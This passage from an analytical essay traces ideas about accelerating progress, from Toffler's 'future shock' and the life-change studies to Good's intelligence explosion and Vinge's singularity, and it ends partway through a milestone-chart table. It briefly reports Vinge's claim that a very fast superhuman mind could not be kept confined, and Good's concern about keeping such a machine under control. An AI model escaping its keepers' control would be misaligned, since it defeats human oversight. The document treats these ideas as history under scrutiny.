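Particle accelerators show that the answer can also depend on the measure used. Platt asked whether physicists could raise beam energies by another factor of 100,000 in 35 years, and said many doubted it. By 2000 the largest machine, Fermilab's Tevatron near Chicago, accelerated particles to about 900 billion electron volts, only 30 times the 1960s figure. But it collided two such beams head-on, which makes far more of their energy available for creating new particles. To match that against a stationary target, a single beam would have needed about 1,700 trillion electron volts, nearly 60,000 times the earlier energy. Platt was right about cost, though,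 which was part of the reason Congress cancelled a much larger American collider in 1993.

Price had anticipated the objection. He wrote that a curve near its ceiling may fluctuate wildly, or may "escalate", starting a new phase of growth from the level where the old one stopped. The founding of universities had escalated in this way at the end of the Middle Ages. He could still answer that every new science has to recruit from the same population and draw on the same national budget, so a new field can replace an old one without raising the total. This is a good answer about the size of science, which is what he measured, but a weaker one about discoveries, because a better instrument can let the same number of people find out more.

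Platt made a similar concession, writing that new areas of exponential progress "may appear again and again". But he expected the research budget to constrain all of them, and he thought that the first jump in a field usually changes people's lives more than later ones do. The second point holds for travel, where only so much time is left to save. It fits computers less well, since each large improvement let people use them for new things.

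Stent would have been the least troubled, because he thought new technology makes life more comfortable and so weakens ambition further. But his argument applies only to minds that lose ambition when they are comfortable and that find some questions too hard to answer. He seems to have recognized this, because, as Vinge pointed out, he said that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough by itself to invalidate his projections.

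## Toffler: change faster than people can absorb

Gunther Stent expected rapid progress to make people too comfortable to want more of it. A year after Stent's book came out, the American journalist Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that rapid progress was making people ill. Toffler had no doubt that change was accelerating, but he cared little about when the acceleration would end. He wanted to know how much change a person can absorb, and he thought people would reach their limit well before technology reached any limit.

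Toffler introduced the term "future shock" in "The Future as a Way of Life", a 1965 essay in the magazine *Horizon*. In a 1994 interview quoted in Wikipedia's article on *Future Shock*, he explained it by analogy with culture shock, which travellers suffer in a country where the usual cues mislead them. With future shock, a person stays in one place and the culture changes around them. Toffler thought future shock was worse because most travellers can go home.

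Toffler described future shock in more medical terms in the book than in the essay. *Why all of us need to be futurists* (Boing Boing, 2016) reproduces a passage from the essay that imagines a whole society, including its "most traditional members", suddenly moved into a new world. In the book, Toffler changed the phrase to "most irrational members" and called future shock "a real sickness". He defined it as the physical and psychological distress caused by overloading the body's adaptive systems and a person's ability to make decisions. This is a bolder claim than the essay's, because a widespread sickness ought to show up in medical records.

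### Eight hundred lifetimes

Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into lifetimes of about 62 years, which gives roughly 800. People spent 650 of these in caves. Writing has existed for only the last 70, large numbers of people have seen print only in the last six, and electric motors have been in use only in the last two. Most of the goods in daily use in 1970 were developed in the 800th lifetime.

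The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it can't show that people would reach their limit in the 800th lifetime. Toffler quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said that almost as much had happened since his birth as before it. This is true of every generation if growth is steady and fast enough, as is Price's line about living scientists, which Toffler also repeated.

Toffler wrote that output in the rich countries was doubling about every 15 years and that "the doubling times are shrinking", which would make growth faster than exponential. He explained this as a loop in which people put a workable idea to use, the new technology spreads, and its spread gives people more ideas. The loop speeds up if each step takes less time than it used to.

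As evidence, Toffler cited Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute, who had measured how long household appliances took to go from first sale to peak production. The average was 34 years for a group introduced before 1920, including the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, but only eight years for a group introduced between 1939 and 1959. The interval may have shortened, but these figures exaggerate how much. Even the oldest appliances in the later group had been on sale for only 31 years when Toffler's book appeared, so none of them could have taken 34 years to peak.

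One of his other figures was wrong. He reported that the world's urban population was growing by 6.5 percent a year and would double within eleven years. By United Nations estimates, it grew by about a third over those eleven years.

### Transience, novelty and diversity

Toffler connected these trends with daily life by picturing a person's experience as a channel through which situations flow. Each situation involves things, places, people, organizations and ideas, and lasts for a certain time. He argued that social change puts pressure on people in three ways.

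Transience is the rate at which a person's relationships with these things turn over. Toffler's example was the Barbie doll, which girls could trade in for an improved model, while their mothers had kept one doll until it fell apart. Novelty is the share of situations for which past experience is a poor guide. Diversity is the number of options, which Toffler thought could grow until choosing became a burden, which he called overchoice. Someone who moves to a new city for a new job faces all three. He has left most of his acquaintances behind, he doesn't know how the office works, and he has to choose a neighbourhood, a school and a doctor.

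Toffler also thought people learn as children how long things usually last, from a meal to a friendship. Those who keep adjusting these expectations cope better with acceleration, because a short-lived job or friendship surprises them less.

The three pressures don't always rise together, though. Toffler counted paper napkins, disposable cigarette lighters and $1.29 paper dresses as evidence of transience, but replacing a paper napkin with an identical one requires no adaptation. A family that moves between two suburbs with the same shops and the same kind of school lives much as it did before. Turnover can therefore rise a lot without bringing people closer to the limit of how much change they can absorb.

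### Why the body was supposed to set a limit

Toffler looked to the nerves and hormones to explain why people can absorb only so much change. When the brain receives a signal that matches nothing it has stored, the pupils widen, the muscles tense and the nerves release a little adrenaline. Psychologists call this the orientation response. If the pressure lasts, the pituitary gland prompts the adrenal glands to make hormones that raise blood pressure and turn fat and protein into energy. Toffler argued that each of these reactions wears the body down slightly, so a society that keeps increasing novelty will eventually damage people's health.

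Toffler cited experiments by Lennart Levi, a stress researcher in Stockholm. When Levi showed male medical students film clips of murder and torture, the adrenaline in their urine rose by an average of 70 percent. Stress hormones also rose in a group of young office workers when they watched a comedy. Toffler concluded that the body reacts to both pleasant and unpleasant excitement. But people choose to watch comedies, and a rise in adrenaline during a film does not show lasting harm.

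Toffler admitted that researchers had less direct evidence about the effects of too much stimulation than of too little. He filled the gap with extreme cases, including a British soldier in Burma who fell asleep under machine-gun fire and a girl who calmly bought a record in a shop that a tornado was tearing apart. He saw the same confusion, irritability and apathy in soldiers, disaster victims and badly disoriented travellers. But soldiers and disaster victims are also in danger of death, and many have just lost friends or homes. Fear and grief could explain much of their behaviour without any general limit on how much change people can absorb.

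### The life-change scale

Toffler's best evidence came from Thomas Holmes, a physician at the University of Washington, and the psychiatrist Richard Rahe, who had found a way to measure the amount of change in someone's life. According to *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), Holmes and Rahe asked 394 people to rate a list of events by how much readjustment each required, whether or not the event was welcome. Marriage had an arbitrary value of 500, and the raters scored the other events relative to it. Holmes and Rahe then averaged the ratings and divided by ten to get "life change units".

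The death of a spouse scores 100 units, marriage 50, pregnancy 40 and a minor violation of the law 11. A woman who marries, becomes pregnant and gets a speeding ticket in the same year scores 101, one more than a woman whose only change was her husband's death. This is because the theory held that the amount of change mattered, regardless of whether the change was good or bad. Rahe found that people who scored around 150 over a year usually stayed healthy for the next year, while those who fell ill had typically scored above 300.

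In August 1967, Rahe and Commander Ransom Arthur of the United States Navy tested whether the scale could predict illness. They surveyed roughly 3,000 men on three cruisers in San Diego harbour about the previous year. The ships then spent six months at sea, and the men aboard had much the same food, work and doctors. Near the end of the voyage, research teams flew out and checked the medical records. The tenth of the men with the most life change had suffered one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least, and their illnesses tended to be more severe.

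This was a good design because the sailors answered before they fell ill, whereas patients who already know they are ill may search their memories harder for upsetting events. Toffler wrote of the research as a whole that "seldom were the results of an experiment less ambiguous".

### How strong the link was

The link between life change and illness was real but weak. Johnson and Sarason (1978), in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*, found that the correlation between life-change scores and measures of illness or distress was usually between 0.2 and 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Life change therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the variation between people in illness or distress. If both scores and illness follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.3 means that only about 60 percent of people with above-average scores have above-average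 illness, compared with 50 percent if there were no relationship. Toffler's comparison of the top and bottom tenths of the crew leaves out the other 80 percent, whose scores differed less and were less useful for predicting illness.

In a less successful study, Navy researchers gave the questionnaire to 687 enlisted men on an attack carrier at the start of a six-month deployment to Vietnam. Scores based on weights that civilians had supplied failed to predict who would fall ill. The researchers then calculated new weights from the sailors' own data, but because these were fitted to illnesses that had already occurred, they need to be tested on a second crew.

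Even Rahe and Arthur became more cautious. In *Life Change and Illness Studies* (1976), they wrote that the early work had led to "simplistic" explanations, and that about 30 percent of people with very high scores in the Seattle studies had not fallen ill in the following year. They now thought that several things come between an event and a diagnosis, including how a person sees the event, how he copes, how much support he has and whether he reports his symptoms. Reporting matters a great deal on a ship, because medical records count only the men who went to the sick bay.

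Critics also objected that some events on the list could be symptoms or results of illness. Johnson and Sarason cite an estimate that this was true of as many as 29 of the 42 events on an early version. A change in sleeping habits, for example, might be the first sign of a depression that a doctor diagnoses a month later. This can't fully explain the link between life events and illness, because other researchers still found a link when they counted only events outside a person's control.

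The more damaging question for Toffler was whether good changes also make people ill. He had insisted that the rate of change has effects "quite apart from" its direction. But Johnson and Sarason describe a study in which only undesirable events were associated with depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Sarason and colleagues later found that only undesirable events were associated with illness among students at a Navy submarine school, and that the link was stronger for those with little social support. If only bad events do harm, the research is about misfortune, which is much older than rapid change. However, Wallace and colleagues cite a study of Florida residents in which the full list of events predicted stress symptoms better than the undesirable events alone.

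Researchers still use the scale, though usually for more modest purposes. *Psychological Stress and Anxiety in Autoimmune Diseases* uses the original 43 events but warns against treating a score as proof of what caused an individual's disease. Results for particular diseases often conflict. *Chronic psychosocial stress* lists a 2009 review of eight studies that found no significant link between stressful events and breast cancer, and a 2013 review of seven studies that found about 50 percent higher odds of the disease after a "striking" event.

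Even a strong correlation would have left a gap in Toffler's argument, because the scale measures changes in one person's life and his theory is about changes in society. Many of the most heavily weighted items, such as the death of a spouse or another close relative, have nothing to do with new technology. A farmer's wife in 1700 used almost the same tools as her grandmother, but she could easily have scored higher than a woman in 1970 because she was far more likely to lose a child or be widowed young.

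### Who was supposed to be suffering

People have some control over how much change they take on. Toffler himself reported that French housewives refused to buy throw-away curtains, and that many of 517 English scientists and engineers who moved to North America seemed to prefer its faster pace. The futurist Andy Hines, in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), thinks people have proved more adaptable than Toffler expected, though he grants that others could argue for Toffler's view.

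Toffler also divided humanity by pace of life. He put about 70 percent among the "people of the past", who lived by hunting or farming much as their ancestors had, and about 25 percent among the people of the present, in industrial societies. Only 2 or 3 percent, in places such as New York, London and Tokyo, already lived at the pace of the future. This last group was the most exposed to rapid change and should have been the first to suffer future shock. Yet Toffler wrote that they were richer and better educated than everyone else and lived longer, though their wealth may have protected them.

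*Future Shock* (1971), an essay in the computer files of John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Stanford, shares its title with Toffler's book but disputes that change was accelerating. It distinguishes the pace of technical advance from the pace at which technology changes how people live. Nuclear power was a great technical advance, but it made no difference to someone pressing a light switch. Between 1890 and 1930, electric light, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio came into common use. The essay argues that technology had changed daily life much more slowly since then, and that the stress of the late 1960s came from social and political upheaval, so slowing down technology would have been the wrong remedy.

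Complaints about the pace of life are also much older than Toffler's book. The Marginalian (2011), writing about a film based on it, remarks that societies have always feared new technology and then adapted to it. In *American Nervousness* (1881), the American physician George Beard blamed steam power, the telegraph and newspapers, among other things, for an epidemic of nervous exhaustion. Henry Adams thought that the average mind had given up by 1850. If people had a fixed limit on how much change they could absorb, and change kept accelerating, it is odd that observers placed them at that limit in 1850, 1881 and 1970.

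Toffler unintentionally supplied a possible explanation for the feeling that change is accelerating. He noted that a two-year wait is 4 percent of a fifty-year-old's life so far but more than 13 percent of a fifteen-year-old's, and suggested that this is why time seems to pass faster with age. If he was right, every generation will feel the world speeding up as its members grow older, even if the world changes at a constant rate.

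### Toffler's answer and his remedies

Toffler had anticipated some of this. He called it a "glib notion" that people can adapt without limit, and pointed out that, as biological organisms, they can survive only within certain ranges of temperature, pressure and oxygen. That is a fair reason to think a limit exists, but it doesn't show where the limit is. He also wrote that many people deny change because it frightens them, such as the middle-aged who tell themselves that youth was always rebellious. This makes the theory hard to test, since distress counts as future shock and calm can count as denial.

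Toffler was more modest about the theory as a whole, presenting it as a first approximation, like a medieval map that was full of errors but still useful to explorers. He did not think change was bad in itself. He argued that people do best within an "adaptive range" and that too little stimulation also harms them.

Toffler proposed ways to manage change without stopping it. He advised individuals to keep "stability zones", parts of life that stay the same while others change. Someone starting a new career, for example, might avoid moving house that year. People going through the same upheaval, such as a divorce or a first job, could meet in temporary groups. He also proposed "enclaves of the past", communities that would keep a slower pace for those who wanted one. He wanted schools to teach children to imagine several possible futures.

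Toffler suggested that governments appoint a technology ombudsman to investigate complaints about harmful uses of technology, and set up a system for examining major inventions before companies released them. Citizens would debate long-term goals in public assemblies, which he called anticipatory democracy. These proposals don't depend on future shock being a disease, since a country might sensibly screen new technologies for pollution or accidents even if people could adapt to any amount of novelty.

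### Rosa's three kinds of acceleration

William Ogburn used "cultural lag" to describe one part of society changing more slowly than another, and Toffler added a lag between society and the individual. But Toffler often wrote as if faster machines, faster social change and busier people were a single process. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa separated them in *Social Acceleration* (German 2005, English 2013).

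| Kind of acceleration | What speeds up | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Transport, communication and production | Speed, or output per hour |
| Social change | The rate at which experience goes out of date as a guide to action | How long jobs, households and customs last |
| Pace of life | The number of things people do or experience in a given time | Time diaries, and surveys of how rushed people feel |

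None of these has to follow from another. Faster technology should give people more free time, and it makes them busier only if the extra things they do take more time than it saves. Suppose a letter takes ten minutes to write and an email takes five. Someone who used to write ten letters a day saves 50 minutes by writing ten emails instead, but spends an extra 100 minutes if he writes 40. Rosa thought modern societies usually resemble the second case, partly because businesses compete on speed and partly because people hope to fit more experience into one life.

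This distinction makes part of Toffler's claim testable. Toffler treated frequent moves as a leading sign of transience and called Americans who moved often "new nomads". According to the Census Bureau, about 20 percent of Americans moved house each year in the 1960s, but by 2019 the figure was just under 10 percent. On this measure, social change slowed during the decades in which personal computers, the internet and smartphones arrived.

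The pace of life is harder to judge because its two measures conflict. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst compared American time diaries from 1965 and 2003 and found that men had gained at least six hours of leisure a week and women at least four. Yet the sociologist John Robinson found that the share of Americans who said they always felt rushed rose from about a quarter in 1965 to about a third by the mid-1980s. Rosa would explain this by saying that people were packing more activities into each free hour. Researchers can check this by counting the activities in the diaries, as long as people in both periods recorded their days in equal detail.

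## Von Neumann, Good and Vinge: from fast progress to greater-than-human minds

Alvin Toffler expected accelerating change to run into a limit in the human body. Fifteen years before *Future Shock*, the mathematician John von Neumann had argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* that it was already running into a different limit, the size of the Earth. *Fortune* published the article in June 1955, when von Neumann was a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission. He had worked on the atomic bomb and on some of the first electronic computers.

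### An Earth too small for its technology

Von Neumann thought faster technology had seldom shortened large undertakings, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most of them. Instead, people had used the speed to do bigger things in the same time. For example, an army that once took a month to cross a province could cross half a continent in a month by rail. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, there was always more territory to expand into, which relieved the tensions that new technology created.

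Von Neumann thought that by 1955 there was almost no territory left for faster technology to expand into. Once an operation covers the whole globe, greater speed can't make it larger. His clearest evidence was military. He wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small as military units, and that better aircraft and communications alone might since have made Russia too small as well. Nuclear weapons only completed the trend. He thought they made the world less stable, because a minor invention could now decide a war before the other side had time to devise a defence.

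He expected the crisis to grow until 1980 and said nobody could tell how it would end. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would be able to alter the climate of whole regions. Neither has happened. He also noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

Von Neumann saw no point in banning dangerous technologies, because useful and harmful ones are too closely linked to separate. A ban would also have to be worldwide, and an authority powerful enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their disputes. He recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and thought humanity had a good record of surviving similar tests. The crisis he described was severe, but people would still be making the decisions.

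His argument assumes that human reaction times stay the same while machines get faster. In "Defense in Atomic War", another article from the mid-1950s, he estimated that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which amounts to a thousandfold increase in ten years. He expected computers to help with industrial and economic planning, but he did not consider in either article what would follow if machines took over the thinking, which was the slow part.

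### One sentence in a memoir

After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these appeared to be approaching some essential singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

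These are Ulam's words. In the sentence before, he quotes von Neumann directly on the possibility that people will lose interest in science, but the sentence about the singularity has no quotation marks. Ulam didn't date the conversation or say which of them used the word "singularity". The evidence for von Neumann's view is therefore one friend's summary of a conversation. Ulam had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline, and the sentence was already in it. In December 1957 and January 1958 he exchanged letters about the draft with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the institute where von Neumann had worked, and Oppenheimer answered that he would not change a word.

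The summary also gives no cause. The 1955 article suggests that von Neumann was thinking of weapons and a crowded planet. But Ulam reports that von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata and took a close interest in the nervous system, so he may have been thinking of intelligent machines too.

"Essential singularity" is a technical term that both men knew well. Near such a point, a function has no single limit, not even infinity. For example, e^(1/x) grows without bound as x approaches zero from above, but sinks to zero as x approaches from below. If x can be a complex number, the function comes as close as you like to any value. If von Neumann meant the term strictly, he meant that nobody could tell what the outcome would be, which fits his 1955 remark that nobody could say how the crisis would end. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant it strictly.

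### Good's machine that designs machines

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War, proposed a specific cause of accelerating progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

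Good's argument doesn't depend on a law of history. If invention had stood still for 500 years and one workshop then built his machine, it could begin designing its successors just as well as if it had arrived after a century of steady doublings. Conversely, the stock of inventions could double every decade without anyone ever building such a machine. In Good's account the inventors themselves improve, whereas in William Ogburn's they stay much the same while the stock they draw on grows.

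Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be left far behind follows from his definition, since the first machine already far surpasses every human before it designs anything. The explosion itself is less certain, because "even better machines" could mean only slightly better ones. Suppose the second machine is 50 percent more capable than the first, the third 25 percent more capable than the second, the next 12.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none is ever 2.4 times as capable as the first. A runaway requires gains that shrink more slowly than this, if they shrink at all, and Good did not estimate how large the gains would be.

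Good gave more attention to whether anyone would build the first machine. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He offered no evidence for the factor of two, but his argument depends only on the extra cost being small compared with the value of the result. He thought the machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the machine might do enormous harm instead.

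Good guessed his dates rather than deriving them from a trend. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, quotes his 1959 estimate that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Nobody did, but this doesn't refute the mechanism, which doesn't depend on a particular date.

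### Vinge's first version

Vernor Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His "first in-print fling at the Singularity", as he calls it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, was a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", which he compared to the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass far beyond human understanding. This passage is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*.

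The passage begins with greater intelligence and moves directly to the limits of human understanding, without mentioning accelerating progress. Vinge's evidence that these limits already mattered came from science fiction, his own field. He wrote that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

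### Acceleration as the premise, intelligence as the cause

Vinge presented the full argument at a NASA symposium in Ohio in March 1993. He opened by calling the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the twentieth century. Henry Adams might have written the same about his own century. Vinge then argued that the world was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and that its "precise cause" was the imminent creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence.

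Vinge described four routes to such an entity:

- Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since only one has to succeed. But the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so they could all fail together. In comments from 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the fourth also depends on hardware indirectly.

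Vinge thought the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He believed a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He had hoped this route would also be safer, but decided he couldn't be sure. One of his reviewers pointed out that it could create a sinister elite, and Vinge noted that humans evolved to be competitive over millions of years and that a newly designed machine might lack this competitiveness.

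Vinge used an analogy with natural selection to explain why greater intelligence should speed up progress. Animals can solve new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, with the world testing each solution. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A machine that ran these mental simulations at much higher speed would make a comparable leap. Such machines could also create still more intelligent ones in even less time.

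The analogy supports the claim that a new kind of mind can change the pace of progress, but it is weaker evidence that the change would be quick. According to Ogburn, people with modern brains changed their tools very slowly until they had built up a large stock of knowledge. Vinge could reply that a machine would start with all that knowledge. But the machine would still have to wait for some answers, because nobody can simulate a process without first knowing how it works.

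### What Vinge changed in von Neumann and Good

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann meant normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he explained that both of them expected the future to become unknowable, von Neumann because technology would become so advanced and Vinge because it would create something smarter than people. Vinge's reading agrees with the 1955 article, although Ulam's sentence is too short to confirm it.

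His criticism of Good was less fair. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good did call the machine an invention and hope that it would be docile, but he also mentioned that the human race might become redundant. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he had written that the outcome might be either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

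Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind thinks as a person does, but faster. If it ran a million times faster than its keepers, it would have about 19,000 years to think of a way out for every week that passed for them, so Vinge thought nobody could keep such a mind locked up. A strongly superhuman mind would be better as well as faster. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

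Vinge differs from earlier writers on acceleration in distinguishing faster minds from greater-than-human ones. A faster human mind would fit centuries of ordinary invention into a few days, but people could in principle follow the results afterwards. Vinge expected the real break to come from strong superhumanity, because people could not understand such a mind however much time they had, just as a dog given extra time could not understand a human one. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like.

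### The wall that novelists met

Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effects. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep their stories consistent with known science, had once put godlike beings millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even stories about interplanetary travel seemed to belong beyond it.

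This is weak evidence about the future. It shows that some well-informed people found a superhuman world hard to imagine. But novelists, unlike forecasters, need characters whom readers can understand. In the 2003 comments, Vinge also wrote that authors had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. He used such tricks himself in novels set partly in a "Slow Zone", where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years.

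Vinge listed other symptoms. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until truly productive work belonged to a shrinking elite. New ideas would also spread faster. He said that when he began writing, a radical idea took decades to become familiar, but by 1993 it seemed to take about 18 months, though he joked that he might be losing his imagination with age. The loss of skilled work to machines is the more useful sign because it bears on whether machines are catching up with human abilities, while faster-spreading ideas would fit almost any law of acceleration.

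### What the hardware trend can date

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge based his forecast largely on how steadily computer hardware was improving.

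To turn that trend into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how far computers are from matching the brain. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and the participants disagreed widely about this gap. Some thought the largest computers needed to become at most a thousand times more powerful to match the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, so that the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion.

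If computing power doubles every T years, the time needed to close a gap is

years = T × log₂(gap).

Ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024, enough to close a gap of three orders of magnitude. A gap of ten orders takes about 33 doublings. If each doubling takes 18 months, computers match the brain after 15 years if the gap is three orders and about 50 years if it is ten. The table also gives the results for doubling times of one and two years, counting from 1992.

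| Gap in 1992 | Doublings | One-year doubling | 18-month doubling | Two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 10 billion times | 33 | 2025 | 2042 | 2058 |

The two groups' estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of ten million, but at 18 months per doubling their dates are only 35 years apart. Each factor of ten delays the date by about five years. Most of the participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of 10 to 40 years, which at the same pace implies that computers fell short of the brain by a factor of between a hundred and a hundred million. As long as the doublings continue, a forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still get roughly the right decade.

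The doubling time is uncertain. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) found that computing power per dollar had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. Von Neumann had already reported a doubling nearly every year between 1945 and 1955, but he was describing the machines' total capacity, regardless of cost.

A forecast of AI progress based on the price of computing power can be decades too early, because AI programs may not get more power as it becomes cheaper. Moravec found that the power available to a typical AI program hardly changed between 1960 and 1990. Computing power became much cheaper, but AI researchers' budgets shrank about as quickly, from ten-million-dollar machines to ten-thousand-dollar ones. Even with perfect knowledge of the hardware trend, a forecaster in 1960 who expected AI programs to follow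 it would have been wrong for thirty years.

Even with reliable figures, the calculation gives only the date when computers match the brain's raw power. Vinge expected many false starts with the software, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after the hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also took seriously the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept every date in the table and expect only faster computers. The case for a break depends on what a machine could do once it was powerful enough.

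### If nothing ever wakes up

Vinge wrote that if the larger estimates of the brain's power, or the arguments of Penrose and Searle, turned out to be right, hardware improvement would begin to level off early in the twenty-first century. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. People would have very powerful machines but no intellectual runaway. Vinge thought they would probably see this as a golden age and also as the end of progress, much as Gunther Stent had predicted. The 50-year figure in the calculation therefore assumes that the trend could last for 50 years without help from smarter designers, which Vinge doubted.

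Stent thought progress would level off because people would lose the will to go on, while Vinge imagined it leveling off because engineers who still wanted better machines could not manage the complexity. In 2003 Vinge wrote that he had left out the strongest argument against the singularity, which was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organize it. He half-jokingly called this Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power.

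Under this law, every doubling of hardware adds the same amount of effectiveness. If hardware doubles every 18 months, the effectiveness of software grows linearly. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase in hardware would only double the total gain. Hardware could then grow exponentially without any acceleration in what the machines can do. Vinge never claimed that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. He recommended watching whether large software projects kept failing and whether engineers learned to build systems by methods closer to biology.

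### A singularity without infinity

In 1998 Vinge replied to commentaries on his idea and reduced it to two claims. The first was that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence. The second was that this intelligence would lead to kinds of progress that people would find harder to understand than past advances. He now called a sudden leap in the speed of progress just a plausible side effect, which he expected mostly by analogy with the past.

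In *Singularity*, a message from the same year, the economist Robin Hanson argued that many people accept that radical changes are possible over a billion years, and that Vinge's claim was remarkable because it compressed them into a few years. Hanson thought it reasonable to acknowledge that the transition might be slower, but wrote that this was no substitute for analyzing why it should be fast. This is a strong objection to Vinge's timetable, but it has less force against the two claims he had kept, since neither is about how long the transition would take.

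Vinge also became less sure that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He still leaned toward that view, but he had come to find it plausible that the conscious part of such a mind would be no deeper than a person's, with far better intuition beneath it, just as people already rely on mental processes that they don't notice. If so, people might be able to understand its decisions in outline, even if they could not have made them, and the future would be less opaque than Vinge had suggested in 1993.

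He also conceded that the word "singularity" had misled people into thinking that something would become infinite. At the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, Vinge explained that in mathematics a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, and that nothing there has to be infinite. The graph of |x|, for example, falls to zero in a straight line and rises again in another. Its height at the corner is 0, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1. In physics, he said, the word suggests a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less predictable. His reading list for the talk included Johansen and Sornette's paper on world population, which uses a curve that goes to infinity, and he noted that it approached the subject "from a very different direction".

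In the same talk, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours, from a soft one, which would take years. He found it hard to be optimistic about the hard kind, because it would resemble a natural disaster and leave people no time to plan. A soft takeoff might be so gradual that people disagreed about when it began and ended. In that case, a chart of technical progress might show no sudden jump, and people could find the break only by looking at who or what was doing the inventing.

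## Does history speed up, or only the way it is counted?

Vernor Vinge began his 1993 talk by asserting that progress was accelerating, without trying to prove it. Writers who do try often draw a milestone chart, which shows the major turning points of history getting closer together toward the present. Some of these charts cover ten billion years and look very regular. But people choose the turning points, and they know and care more about recent events than distant ones. A chart could therefore show acceleration even if important events had always occurred at the same rate.

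### How a milestone chart works

A chartmaker lists turning points with their dates, then plots the time between each one and the next against how long ago it happened. Both axes are usually logarithmic, because the ages run from billions of years down to a few. The six entries below come from a list of 27 by the physicist Theodore Modis, reproduced in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018).

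| Turning point | Years ago | Gap to the next | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Printing, the scientific method | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
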